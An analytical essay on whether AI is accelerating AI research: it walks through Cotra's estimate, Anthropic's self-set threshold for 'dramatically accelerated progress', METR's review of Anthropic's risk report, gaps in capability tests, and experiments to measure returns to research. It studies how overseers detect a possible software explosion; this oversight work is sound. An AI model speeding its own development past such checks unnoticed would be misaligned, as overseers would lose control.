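1. Progress comes from training compute as well as better software. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software must improve more than twice as fast to double the total. With software supplying two thirds of earlier progress, it must improve 2.5 times as fast, because 1/3 + 2/3 × 2.5 = 2. If it supplied half, the answer is three times.
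2. Better software comes from experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally and the supply of chips for experiments doesn't change, software progress rises with the square root of labour. Cotra allows for a speed-up of two to three times, which requires four to nine times as much labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so merely holding the new pace takes more and more labour. Cotra's rough guess for the present is tenfold.

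Each step depends on an assumption about research that nobody has tested inside a laboratory. If computing power and labour are strong complements, for example, no amount of extra labour could have produced the speed-up. The close match with the staff polls is some evidence for the estimate, but people are bad at judging their own productivity, and the assumptions could be adjusted to match several other numbers too.

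### The threshold Anthropic set for itself

Anthropic's safety policy of July 2026 describes a threshold of "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, the threshold is met when overall progress is at least twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI, rather than growth in computing power, is a plausible cause.

Anthropic's early evidence on this subject was weak. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found its conclusion inadequately supported, though METR agreed from other evidence that the risk was very low. The staff survey was small and coarsely worded, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the argument left out how much AI might speed up research before it could automate all of it.

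In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. According to Benzinga (2026), the company had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. The private version of Anthropic's report gave a central estimate of just under two times, according to Brinsa, and METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the report's leading indicators.

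METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe but had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published the review almost four months later, on 5 November. That week Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, while Cotra thought the company had already met it.

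Much of the disagreement is about whether Anthropic must show that its pace has doubled or show that it hasn't. With errors as large as those in METR's main estimate, Anthropic could be confident of a doubling only when the measured speedup reached about 2.5 times. If it acted as soon as it could no longer rule out a doubling, it would act at about 1.4 times. A company could switch between these standards without breaking a rule that specifies only "twice". Anthropic's slow stretch before late 2025 adds to the problem, because the policy's baseline is the fastest earlier pace, while METR's is the period from March 2024 to October 2025.

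### What the tests miss

The assessment covers tasks with clear answers, and even those are becoming less useful as measures. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". They updated METR's tests by adding tasks that take people much longer and some open-ended ones.

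Models did much worse where success required judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one task in which models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results.

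This weakens the case that full automation is close, but it is unclear by how much. A score of zero is as uninformative as a perfect one. For example, if models had produced twenty designs and none was useful, their true success rate could still be as high as 14%. Forecasters also can't extrapolate from zero, so they have to wait for the first successes or find a finer measure, such as partial credit for a design that needed only small repairs.

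### Why a doubled pace is not a value of *r*

METR compared two average paces. The returns to research, *r*, describe how the pace changes afterwards, as better software does more research on harder problems. Suppose two laboratories have fully automated their research and now improve their software at twice the human pace of one doubling every 4.5 months. Labour has the same effect in both (λ = 0.5), but ideas get harder to find at different rates.

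| Laboratory | β | *r* | Pace now | Months until software is ten times as good | Pace by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.35 | 1.43 | 2 | 6.3 | 2.8 |
| Second | 0.70 | 0.71 | 2 | 9.5 | 1.3 |

Today's measurement is the same for both, although the first is exploding and the second is slowing down. Repeating the measurement would distinguish them fairly soon. Their error ranges would not overlap if they were proportionally as wide as METR's 95% interval. They would overlap slightly if they were as wide as the range produced by different ways of analysing the tests.

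A doubled pace doesn't show what the reproduction number *R* is either, because *R* doesn't depend on speed. Faster growth in training compute, hiring or computing power for experiments could be mistaken for feedback, and METR ruled out only the first.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding bears more directly on *r* and counts against a value far below 1 in the near future. But Anthropic redacted the analysis, and a bottleneck in chips for experiments might appear only when labour becomes much more plentiful. METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

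### Experiments that would measure it

Ho and Whitfill (2025) propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets, which is a good way to find out whether a shortage of chips would hold back a software explosion. The table shows why the budgets should vary widely. It assumes that labour and computing now matter equally and that doubling both doubles progress. A value of 1 is the normal pace of progress.

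| Computing and labour are | Four times the labour, same chips | A hundred times the labour, same chips | Same labour, a hundredth of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes (σ = 2) | 2.25 | 30 | 0.30 |
| In between (σ = 1) | 2.0 | 10 | 0.10 |
| Complements (σ = 0.5) | 1.6 | 2.0 | 0.02 |

Quadrupling a team's labour gives similar results in every row, and chance could easily hide the differences. Multiplying labour by a hundred would distinguish the rows, but no company can do that yet. Cutting a team's chips to a hundredth changes the ratio of labour to chips just as much, costs almost nothing, and makes the rows' results differ by a factor of about three to five. But a team with so few chips can run only small experiments, so the results may not apply to discoveries that work only at full scale.

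Finding *r* also requires knowing how quickly ideas get harder to find. A company could give identical groups of AI agents the same budget to improve training methods from different years. If today's methods are a hundred times as efficient as the oldest ones, and agents improve them a tenth as fast in percentage terms, then 100^(−β) is 0.1 and β is 0.5. The company could then measure λ by running four times as many agents on the same problem. If they progressed twice as fast, λ would also be 0.5 and *r* would be 1. If agents had instead improved today's methods a quarter as fast as the oldest ones, β would be about 0.3 and *r* about 1.7.

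The agents would have to work without knowing about later discoveries, or the old problems would look too easy. That means using models whose training text ends before those discoveries, and such models are weaker researchers.

For *R*, and for METR's figure of 80%, the useful experiment is to withhold new models from randomly chosen teams. Those teams would keep using last year's system while the rest moved to the latest one, and the company would compare what each group added to the next model. The difference would show how much a gain in capability raises research productivity after the losses in review and testing, though discoveries shared between the groups would again make the comparison less accurate. If the latest AI doubles what a team achieves, withholding it from a tenth of the teams would slow the company by only about 5%.
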